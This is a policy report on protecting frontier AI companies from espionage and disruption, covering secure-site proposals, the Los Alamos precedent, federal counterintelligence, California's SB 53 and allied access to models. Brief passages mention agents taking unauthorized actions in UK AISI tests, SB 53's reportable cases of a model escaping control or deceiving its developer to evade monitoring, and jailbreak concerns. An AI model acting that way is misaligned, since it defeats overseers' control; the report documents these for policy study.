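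Other federal plans put AI data centers on guarded land without moving frontier research there. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its nuclear sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. A $100 billion project is converting 3,556 acres at Paducah, according to Park, a writer for the trade publication Forkast. Developers get land and a route to electric power, both of which are scarce elsewhere. Federal ownership alone doesn't bring a data center close to SL5.

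The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI, puts models into the national laboratories. Agencies have committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). AI companies and chipmakers are contributing another $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits (FedScoop, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). Los Alamos, which people hold up as a model for AI companies, is now one of those companies' users. It and its neighbor Sandia lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

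The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 fits the corridor best, because it doesn't require anyone to leave. Model weights stay in enclosures, each inside a single building. A larger isolated network connects those buildings to other guarded facilities, which can include offices in San Francisco. Researchers would work in shielded rooms near home. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state. If the links can't, staff would have to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

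| Proposal | What would move | Who would run it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weights, computing and a few hundred researchers | Companies at first, later the government | About $1 trillion for the largest cluster |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Weights and computing | A public-private partnership under the Energy Department | Well over $300 billion a year |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Copies of models for military and intelligence use | Federal agencies and contractors | No figure in the plan |
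| Paducah | Computing | Developers on federal land | $100 billion |
| Genesis Mission, 2026 | Access to models | The Energy Department, with company help | Over $7 billion so far |
| SL5 draft, 2026 | Weights and computing, with staff in shielded rooms | Companies | No public estimate |

Any of these proposals could also come with an incentive. *Compute in America*, a talk on securing AI data centers, proposes "special compute zones", where the government would speed up energy projects for data centers that meet its security requirements. The government would offer faster approvals instead of a large subsidy, which could appeal to companies waiting years for power.

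### What secrecy achieved at Los Alamos

In 1943 the U.S. Army opened a laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, to design the atomic bomb. The factories that made the uranium and plutonium were far away in Tennessee and Washington State, much as frontier AI companies' data centers are far from their researchers. Several thousand people lived on the mesa by 1945. Censors read their mail, which went to a post office box in Santa Fe, and residents couldn't tell relatives where they lived.

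The secrecy was effective against outsiders. Germany and Japan don't appear to have learned what the laboratory was doing, and most Americans first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. A stranger could not have photographed screens in a nearby café, as the man charged in Palo Alto allegedly did.

Security at Los Alamos failed to stop at least four people who worked there from passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. In June 1945 he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered his help to Soviet officials while on leave in New York. David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were Army technicians. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design, and historians often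 estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Guards and censors caught none of the four during the war. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to him. Prosecutors never charged Hall, and historians publicly identified Seborer only in 2019. Remoteness made little difference because all four could leave the mesa from time to time and take what they knew with them.

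A modern site might protect model weights better than Los Alamos protected its secrets, because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, but it would have the same trouble protecting know-how. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each group to know only what its own work required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held weekly talks where scientists from different groups discussed their problems, because he thought the work would go faster. The talks meant that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, could learn more.

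The comparison is also weak because the laboratory had a single customer. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the public access to their models, and a company that kept its best model inside a secure site would lose the sales that pay for its research. Thiergart and colleagues expect those lost sales to matter less once models can do AI research by themselves, because a model might then be worth more inside the company than on the market.

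### The argument for a secure site

The case for moving researchers as well as computers depends on five premises:

- A foreign state could gain a great deal by stealing or sabotaging frontier AI work.
- Companies can't stop such a state while their staff work in ordinary offices.
- The necessary people would go to a guarded site and work there about as fast as before.
- The site would not be an easier target than the offices it replaced.
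- Outsiders could still check what the company was doing.

Few security specialists dispute the first premise, though the gain may be smaller than it sounds. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a thief might save months of work, which could still decide a close race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 critique, objects that treating AI as a contest between nations helps to create the dangerous contest people fear. A secured American campus might well persuade China to build one too. Supporters can reply that foreign states already spy on technology companies and would hardly stop if the companies kept their security weak.

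The second premise is fairly strong, given how far the companies were from SL5 in the public estimates, but it only supports making offices more secure. A shielded room in San Francisco can have the same locks, guards and isolated network as one in New Mexico. Remoteness mainly adds protection outside working hours, because strangers stand out and fewer conversations take place in public. Aschenbrenner therefore has to give another reason for moving people away, and the spying at Los Alamos suggests that distance is a weak one.

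#### Would the staff go?

Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that getting all the frontier engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard, and that none of them want to. The scientists at Los Alamos were working during a war, and many feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. An AI researcher today can resign and join a competitor in San Francisco the next week. If a company picked 300 core researchers to move and a third refused, it would lose 100 of the people who know most about its models. Its rivals could then hire them, which would spread the know-how the move was meant to protect.

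Supporters reply that the government could require every frontier company to meet the same standard, so that none gained an advantage by not moving. They add that researchers could work at the site for a few months at a time, at higher pay. The site could also be much closer to the companies' current offices. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about 45 miles east of San Francisco, has designed nuclear weapons behind guarded fences since 1952. An AI company with a similar site could let many of its staff stay in their homes, though the same earthquake could hit both its old offices and its new site.

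Vetting may exclude more people than the sites' distance does. Many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. Her task force's draft relies on private vetting in five tiers, with the most thorough checks for people with the most access to the model weights. It leaves open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

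#### Would research slow down?

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow AI research, including safety research. Thiergart expects that AI research would become prohibitively slow if each person saw only a small part of the work, as in secret government programs. RAND says that even SL4 requires significantly more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

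Nobody has measured how much moving to a secure site would slow a frontier company's research. If research there went 20 percent slower, for example, work that takes a competitor 12 months would take 15. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so no company is likely to accept a three-month delay unless its competitors do too.

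Harris and Harris answer that a company has no real lead if another country can steal its work as fast as the company produces it. This argument is persuasive for a government, which cares about the country's position, but less so for OpenAI, which would lose customers to Anthropic long before it lost them to a Chinese rival that had stolen its work. Some people would also welcome the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible, though as part of a push for an international agreement.

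#### Would one guarded site be a single target?

A campus that held a company's researchers, executives and weights would attract the company's enemies. The company would also give up having a second copy elsewhere, which the arithmetic of dispersal showed to be worth far more than a third copy. The security lead of one large data center told Harris and Harris that recovery from a well-aimed attack would take six months to a year. If several companies shared the campus, a single insider or fire could harm them all.

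A company that moves to a secure site could keep an encrypted copy of its weights at another guarded site and train a few people there to run its systems. Each company could also have its own campus, which would cost more but keep most of the protection. Staying in the Bay Area is risky too, since one earthquake could interrupt most of the companies there.

A heavily fortified site could also undermine deterrence by quiet sabotage, because a frightened rival would have to consider attacking it openly.

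#### Could outsiders still oversee the work?

In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a plant that turned out to belong to the Manhattan Project. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned the details of the bomb in April 1945, after becoming president. Most members of Congress voted for the project's funding without knowing what it was for.

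AI companies already make decisions that affect millions of people, and Gibbons compares their chief executives to a president who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority. The public now hears about problems at these companies partly because employees talk to journalists and former colleagues. If the government classified the work, employees could go to prison for talking about it. Officials are already secretive about some AI policy. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for evaluating AI models but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

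Harris and Harris share this concern and want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or small group could use the technology unchecked. Inspectors could also work inside a secure site. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. A secure site could admit people like them after vetting.

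These arrangements would let a few trusted people learn what was happening. They would tell the public less, because a vetted inspector who found something alarming might be allowed to tell only the officials who had approved the work. A government that pays for a secure site should decide in advance what inspectors may publish, since it will have little reason to allow much disclosure later.

The weakest premise of these proposals is that the people needed would move and keep working at the same speed. The case for moving weights and computing is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on researchers agreeing to relocate and most of the computers are already outside the corridor. For researchers, guarded rooms near their homes look like the better investment, at least until someone shows that a remote campus would stop thefts that those rooms would not.

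### What the companies have done without moving

Frontier companies have adopted some of RAND's measures at their existing sites. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including approval by a second person for sensitive actions and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security by limiting discussion of some projects to staff who had been briefed on them, keeping some technology on offline computers, and using fingerprint checks at certain doors.

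Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works. The December 2025 review gave Anthropic 10 percent on whether it had set measurable security thresholds, because its policy only vaguely indicated how much effort to devote to protection. Some vagueness is sensible, but a trusted auditor could test the defenses and publish a rating without revealing the details.

In November 2026 Anthropic instead delayed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote that the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*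 (2026).

There are no weights of the new model to steal until that training starts. Anthropic's existing models and its researchers' know-how are no safer in the meantime, except where the new protections also cover them. Six weeks is enough time to cut the number of people with access or change how software handles the weights, but far too short for shielded buildings or new security features in chips, which Thiergart and colleagues say companies must plan years ahead. A company would have to start on the buildings now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, their target.

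## What federal agencies and California do to protect and oversee the companies

RAND thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered several of those agencies to offer help to AI companies that want it. California requires the same companies to report certain dangerous incidents involving their models.

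### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One paragraph deals with protecting the companies. It gives four officials 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. They are the secretaries of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and energy, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks. The partnerships may include:

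- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like the kind defense contractors get.

Since the list is optional, the officials could comply by giving companies a few briefings. The list mentions guarding only data centers, and the largest of those are far from the corridor. An employee followed home from work in Palo Alto would therefore benefit only if an agency had picked up a warning and passed it on.

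The DNI's other duties under the memorandum include prioritizing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States and helping to write security rules for the AI that agencies use. None of these duties gives the DNI authority over a private company's security.

Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI director, among others, but did not assign the FBI any task by name. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists the FBI among the agencies that must build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. The memorandum itself assigns that duty to the whole "national security enterprise", to get the newest models to officials quickly. The FBI already leads counterintelligence inside the United States, so it can protect AI companies without a new order. But it has no deadline for doing so and has made no specific commitment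 that Congress could hold it to.

### The July 2026 hearings

The House Intelligence Committee held two relevant hearings. In its notice for the first, held on July 15, the committee said that "significant gaps" in federal counterintelligence had pushed states to act (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The witnesses included Michael Sena, who directs the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, where local, state and federal officers share information about threats in the Bay Area.

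At the second hearing, on July 21, former officials said the intelligence agencies should put more resources into protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms after the September 11 attacks. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, also wanted tougher enforcement of chip export rules.

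These witnesses served presidents of both parties, which gives their agreement some weight, though former security officials rarely recommend spending less on a threat. Defense One's comparison with quantum computing is more persuasive. Recent executive orders assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but the White House has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

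David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, proposed a lasting agreement between the government and the frontier companies in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his later testimony to the same committee. The government would supply classified warnings, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate quickly after an incident. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for controlling access to their systems and monitoring them. Feith would also give smaller companies with important technology a named counterintelligence contact, so that a founder who gets a strange approach knows whom to call. That would cost little, and a handful of officers in the corridor could cover most of the industry.

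### A task force without CISA

On October 4, the day after the memorandum's deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Trump did not say what powers the force would have or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton said he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, and argued that "the risk of not being first is high."

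*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the project doesn't include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and private companies resist attacks. CISA normally works with hospitals, power companies and other businesses that would suffer if someone misused a frontier model or if a model they relied on stopped working. Because CISA is a civilian agency that doesn't spy, a company with foreign customers can cooperate with it more comfortably than with the NSA.

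CISA shares responsibility with the NSA and the Treasury for arrangements to deploy frontier models securely, under the White House's early June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order also encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint warning in September that Chinese companies were distilling American models. However, nobody from CISA is among the leaders of the group that is supposed to coordinate everyone else.

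### What the NSA says it is doing

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not name the companies or give examples of its help. The statement is the clearest public sign that the partnerships Trump ordered in June exist, but the NSA made it in response to bad publicity.

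Two days earlier, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI research in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), which carries Reuters' follow-up, lists three possible rules. Researchers would need government clearances for sensitive work, companies would limit how far customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Media reports also said that AI companies had paused cryptography research under pressure from the agency. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology." It did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

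A good argument for some limits is that banks, hospitals and armies rely on encryption, and publishing a way to break it before a replacement exists could do enormous damage. But a company that accepted help with its security in October could reasonably wonder in December whether it was still free to refuse the agency's requests.

### The FBI in San Francisco

The FBI's San Francisco office covers the whole corridor, including San Jose. The evidence about its strength is worrying but indirect.

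Marcus reports in The Independent that the FBI has reassigned about a quarter of its agents to immigration cases, and up to 40 percent in some big-city offices. According to The Bulwark, former agents say that specialists on China, Russia and Iran now take regular turns on immigration work. A critic of the policy told The Intercept (2026) that 6,500 FBI personnel spent at least an hour of their day on such work in September 2025. That figure could exaggerate the loss, because it includes people who spent as little as an hour a day on immigration. Grace Meng (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked the FBI director about reports that he had fired at least 10 counterintelligence agents and support staff shortly before the war with Iran.

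These figures are national, and the FBI does not publish the number of counterintelligence agents in its San Francisco office. In March 2026, agents there had to redact a decade-old file on Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman, and a suspected Chinese operative, although officials knew of no evidence that Swalwell had done wrong (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kash Patel’s push against Democratic lawmaker raises concerns within FBI* (2026)). The redaction took time away from current cases, but nobody has said how much.

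The office can evidently still handle a case once it has one. It arrested the OpenAI engineer nine days after the company found the recorder, and it took about ten weeks to build the case against the man accused of following Palantir's staff. The region's chief federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, named economic espionage as one of his top priorities in Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). But OpenAI found the recorder itself, Google discovered Ding's startup, and a frightened driver called 911 in the Palantir case. Counterintelligence agents are supposed to find spies nobody has reported, and this slow work is the easiest to drop when agents are needed elsewhere. If that work has suffered in San Francisco, the public might not see any sign of the problem for years.

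According to AFOSI's *From the Valley to the Battlefield*, the Air Force has its own counterintelligence agents in Silicon Valley, one of eight technology hubs where it set up special units under a program that began in 2020. The agents focus on young companies with technology the military might buy, so they supplement the FBI.

### Are AI companies critical infrastructure?

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That definition could easily cover a frontier AI company whose models run in hospitals and banks. In practice, the government works from a list of 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, that doesn't include AI. Parts of an AI company may still fall under the information technology sector, or under the defense industrial base if it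 sells to the military. Trump named critical infrastructure operators and AI companies separately when he listed the groups his task force would consult.

Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would impose few obligations, because most of the system is voluntary. The companies would get one federal agency responsible for working with them, as power companies have in the Energy Department. They could more easily join CISA's programs that give important organizations priority for phone calls and repairs to their communications lines in an emergency, such as an earthquake on the Hayward Fault. A 2022 law also provides for companies in these sectors to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, and CISA's rules determine which companies it covers. Sector status would create no general duty to meet SL4 or SL5 or to have a second team outside California.

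It wouldn't let a company shoot down drones either. Jones explains in his written testimony for the July 21 hearing, *25 Years After 9/11*, that Congress recently gave state and local police a way to act against drones, but that private owners of critical infrastructure still may not jam or destroy them.

The argument for treating the largest data centers this way is stronger. Feith describes a power-line fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, similar to the one in 2024, when about 3,800 megawatts of data-center demand switched to backup power within moments. That is nearly four times the draw of a one-gigawatt AI campus, a size that Feith says is increasingly common. Voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago, though there was no blackout. Equipment failure or tampering at a data center can therefore harm neighbors who never use AI, which gives the government a reason to regulate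 the data center even if it doesn't regulate the company's offices.

### California's incident reports

Most of the binding rules specific to frontier AI companies in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about a month's work for 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company protects the weights of its unreleased models.

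Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

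The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

| Event | Does SB 53 require a report? |
| --- | --- |
| A model deceives its developer in real use, and the risk of catastrophe rises | Yes |
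| A developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt | Yes |
| A spy copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No |
| An employee hides a recorder in a meeting room | No |
| A stranger follows staff home | No |
| An earthquake cuts off the staff who run the models | No, unless a reportable incident follows |

Under California's SB 53, the theft that most worries federal officials could happen in San Francisco without the company having to report it to the state's emergency office. This gap probably reflects the law's focus on dangerous models. The legislature could close it with a short amendment requiring companies to report any known theft of frontier weights confidentially.

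The same office coordinates California's response to earthquakes. After a HayWired earthquake, a company might have to report a problem with a model while the people who read such reports were busy with the disaster. The office could prepare by arranging for a federal agency or another state to receive urgent AI reports while it was overwhelmed.

SB 53 keeps the reports out of public records, though the office may share them with the federal government. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which helps the state learn about incidents that companies fail to report.

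The attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. A single fine would have little effect on OpenAI, but the publicity and demands for documents would matter more. California has other ways to put pressure on the company. In 2025 the attorney general used his power over charities to win safety commitments when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, restructured. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI.

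### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules but spare state laws on child safety and some other subjects. The order did not include frontier safety laws among those exceptions.

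An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour deadline for reports, and a company dealing with an emergency shouldn't have to work out which state's form to file first. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating such a standard, companies would no longer have a duty to report, and only a voluntary review before release would remain.

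### One office and one state

An FBI agent with an urgent warning can visit OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in one day. The FBI's San Francisco office handles enough technology cases to develop specialists, and it can compare reports from several companies. If the companies were spread across five regions, each of the five local offices would handle only an occasional case, and perhaps none would develop specialists.

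Concentration also means that a weakness in the FBI's San Francisco field office affects most of the industry. If five companies share a field office that loses 40 percent of its counterintelligence agents, all five are less protected. If each company had its own field office, the same cut at one office would affect only one company. But the recent reassignments to immigration work were a national policy, and spreading companies across field offices gives little protection against national decisions. Guaranteeing a minimum number of counterintelligence agents in San Francisco would help more, and Congress could require it when it funds the FBI.

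State law depends less on where the offices are. SB 53 has no exception for developers based elsewhere, so a company that moved to Texas but still sold to Californians could expect the state to keep enforcing the law. Having the companies nearby mostly makes enforcement easier, because the witnesses, the documents and many of the employees who might report problems are already in California. It also means that any gap in California's law, such as its omission of quiet theft, affects nearly every American frontier company.

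### Objections to closer ties with intelligence agencies

The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A company that shows it a new weakness in encryption can't be sure whether the agency will help fix the flaw or keep it for spying. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disabled computers around the world, including at British hospitals, using a method that the NSA had developed and failed to keep secret. A rule letting the agency see code-breaking results first would give it more such secrets. Supporters can answer that the NSA understands better than any company which systems depend on a broken encryption method, and could warn their owners first.

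Security clearances are another difficulty because the government normally grants them only to citizens, and many of the companies' researchers are foreign. Help with vetting could therefore turn into screening by nationality, and the companies would then lose many honest staff. Some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

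The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would keep a supplier from switching off military tools during combat, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might also need permission to withdraw its own model. The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Companies are likely to take that provision seriously after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

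Civil-liberties groups worry more about the public. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, but not for surveillance the law already permits, and a classified annex contains further instructions. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so a partnership meant to catch spies could become a way for agencies to learn about ordinary users, even if nobody intended it.

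The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests have weakened the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Its criticism that government does too little and EPIC's that it does too much can both be right, because an administration can cut the civilian staff who check on AI companies while giving intelligence agencies closer access to them.

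Written limits would address part of the privacy objection. A partnership could let companies share technical details of an attack, such as the accounts and servers involved, but require a court order before they share customers' conversations. The government could also publish how many people it had helped to vet and how many it had advised a company not to hire, which would give employees some way to judge whether the vetting was fair. Neither step would reveal anything useful to a foreign spy.

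## How other governments depend on the Bay Area, and whether a company could leave

The US government can give frontier AI companies orders, and California can take them to court. Most other governments can only ask for cooperation, although their banks, hospitals and armed forces use the same models. Several have put staff in the Bay Area to do so in person. In 2026 the US government twice restricted allies' access to Anthropic's strongest models. The same year, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led British officials to try to persuade the company to expand in London.

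### Foreign offices in the Bay Area

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a technology ambassador, the diplomat Casper Klynge. It based him in Silicon Valley, reasoning that a few companies there affected Danes as much as many countries did. A country of six million people has little other influence over companies that size. Klynge left in 2020 to work for Microsoft.

The European Union opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, who had worked on its new rules for online platforms. Companies have a stronger reason to respond to his office, because EU rules bind any company that sells to Europeans.

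Britain sent people to San Francisco to work on the models themselves. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*, from May 2024, lists three purposes: hiring, working with its American counterpart, and meeting more AI researchers. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, also wanted the office to be near the largest AI companies, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The institute planned for a research director to lead a technical team there, in addition to its more than 30 technical staff in London.

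AISI publishes its results under one name, so outsiders can't easily tell what the San Francisco staff contributed. The institute as a whole has had unusual access for a foreign agency. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August AISI's testers caught AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in its lab.

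Foreign groups can meet with Bay Area AI companies without having an office there. In October 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety group from Beijing, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. American researchers mostly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Concordia doesn't speak for the Chinese government, so nobody at the briefing could make or accept an offer. But researchers in both countries can use such meetings to learn how seriously the other side takes the risks, and having the companies close together makes the meetings easier to arrange. Concordia also attended a private AI conference in Berkeley on the same trip.

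### Models, warnings and decisions

Allied governments depend on these companies for models, which their agencies and businesses have built into daily work, and for early warning of dangerous capabilities. If AISI learns before a launch that a model can break into networks, Britain can repair its systems before criminals have a similar model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that hears of a new ability when a closed model launches therefore has perhaps half a year to prepare before open-weight models catch up, and a delay of several weeks uses up a noticeable part of that time.

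California's incident reports don't help much here, because SB 53 gives no foreign government a right to see them.

Finally, other governments depend on decisions that American officials make under American law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring every foreign national from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

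AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Under the order's terms, its British staff could no longer use the model, even if they worked in San Francisco.

The government feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An official who believes a model is dangerous has good reason to stop it before explaining why. But the letter gave no details, so allied governments couldn't judge whether their own users were at risk or how long the ban would last.

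The government standoff that took Anthropic's AI models offline lasted less than three weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the controls had been relaxed, and restored Fable worldwide. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

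In July CNBC reported that the White House now had to approve the lists of partners who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources dispute that (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

### The model Britain didn't get to test

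Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

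On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access, the time between the two news reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests 40 days before the reversal.

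The official's reason makes sense for the United States. A model that finds software flaws will find them in American power plants too, and the government would like to fix those flaws before more people can look for them. But British hospitals run much of the same software, and waiting leaves them exposed for longer. Testing in both countries at once would help both more, unless the Americans think AISI might leak.

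Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the decision was bad for safety generally, since AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. McBride may be right about where Washington is heading, but the capacity Brundage describes gives Britain something to bargain with. If AISI finds faults that American testers miss, excluding it also hurts the United States.

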